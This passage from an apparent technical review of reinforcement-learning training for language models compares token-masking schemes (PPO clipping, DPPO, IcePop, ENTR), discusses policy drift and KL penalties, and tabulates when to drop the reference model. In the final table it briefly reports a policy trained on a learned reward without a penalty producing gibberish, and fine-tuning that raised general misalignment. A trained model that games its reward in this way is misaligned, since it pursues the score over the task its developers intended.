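| Sampling policy | Current policy | Advantage | Ratio | Difference | PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.28 | Ratio mask, 0.5 to 2 | DPPO, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Positive | 100 | 0.01 | Leaves out | Leaves out | Keeps |
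| 0.99 | 0.80 | Negative | 0.81 | 0.19 | Keeps | Keeps | Leaves out |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.30 | Keeps | Leaves out | Keeps |

In the third row, the update would bring the two policies closer together. PPO and DPPO allow this, while the ratio mask ignores the token whichever way the update would move it. However, the two-outcome version of DPPO cannot detect probability moving among the tokens that the policy did not sample.

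In Qi and colleagues' tests with a 30B Qwen model, DPPO was more stable than GRPO and scored higher on AIME 2024. Ivison and colleagues also switched from GRPO to DPPO, which seemed to reduce collapse but did not eliminate it. Their limit of 0.1 on D is too loose for the theorem to guarantee anything for responses of eight tokens or more, so the evidence that the limit works comes from experiments.

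A mask can also fail. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) reports that IcePop was the least stable of five methods in a test on school mathematics problems over several turns. The share of tokens it left out swung between 0.01% and 30%, and the run broke down at step 156. GRPO's entropy went out of control at step 271. The only two methods that remained stable were M2PO and the paper's own method, ENTR, which allows more disagreement where the policy is less certain of the next token. ENTR reached 96% accuracy and M2PO reached 94%, and ENTR left out far fewer tokens. The test covered only one fairly easy task, and *GLM-5* shows that IcePop can work in a much larger project.

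### Total drift

None of these masks limits how far the policy ends up from its starting model, because the sampling policy also changes during training. With DPPO's limit at 0.1, a token's probability could rise from near zero to near one in about ten rounds without exceeding the limit in any of them, and Tmax trains for 500 steps.

A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference keeps changing. In *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of notes on an earlier Kimi model, Jiaqi (2025) derives an objective that takes the policy at the start of each iteration as its reference.

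Limiting how much the policy changes at each step can still be essential. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains some models from scratch, so there is no earlier model worth staying close to. Its GRPO runs penalise divergence from the sampling policy, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling in a task that gave a reward only at the end.

Developers who want to preserve earlier abilities need something else. *GLM-5* goes through reasoning, agent and general stages in turn, and its developers observed that training for one goal after another can erode what the model learned before. They therefore add a final stage of distillation, with saved models from earlier stages as teachers. The policy generates responses to prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token gets the advantage

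ln( π_teacher / π )

This is the log-ratio from the KL penalty with its sign reversed and a teacher in place of the reference. In effect, *GLM-5* omits the penalty while the policy learns new skills, then reintroduces frozen models to restore earlier skills. Unlike the usual penalty, this stage measures divergence on prompts that require the earlier skills, so it can restore only the skills those prompts exercise.

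A developer can also measure total drift without penalising it, by keeping a copy of the starting model on disk and running it every hundred steps on a few hundred varied prompts. This takes very little compute. A sudden rise in divergence would be a reason to test the model more carefully, though it would not prove that the model had become worse.

### Conditions for dropping the reference model

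Few projects have compared the same training with and without a penalty, so much of the evidence for dropping it comes from models that turned out well without one. The conditions below also interact. For example, a long run is less risky with a thorough verifier and frequent tests than with a learned reward and infrequent tests.

| Condition | Favours dropping the reference | Favours keeping it | Evidence |
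|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | A check that covers the whole task, such as a matching answer to a mathematics problem | A learned reward model, or a partial check on tasks the starting model usually does honestly | *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO trained successfully with answer checks. With a learned reward and no penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote gibberish. |
| Length of training | A long run with many new responses, in which the policy must learn solutions that are rare at the start | A short stage with few responses, where noise can have a large effect | NVIDIA's team had to reset its reference when progress stopped. *CoTrace* keeps a penalty for its short stages. Long runs still carry risk, as many of Ivison and colleagues' collapsed after 300 steps. |
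| Need to preserve other behaviour | A model with a narrow purpose, or a later stage that restores lost abilities | A general model that must keep its safe behaviour, with no later repair | *GLM-5* adds distillation at the end. In Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, a penalty cut general misalignment by about 90%. It did not prevent InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks. |
| Available monitoring | Frequent independent tests, saved earlier versions and a measure of disagreement between the two engines | No trusted test of quality, or nobody available to stop a failing run | Ivison and colleagues chose among saved versions with a separate benchmark. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like early stopping, which requires knowing when quality peaks. |
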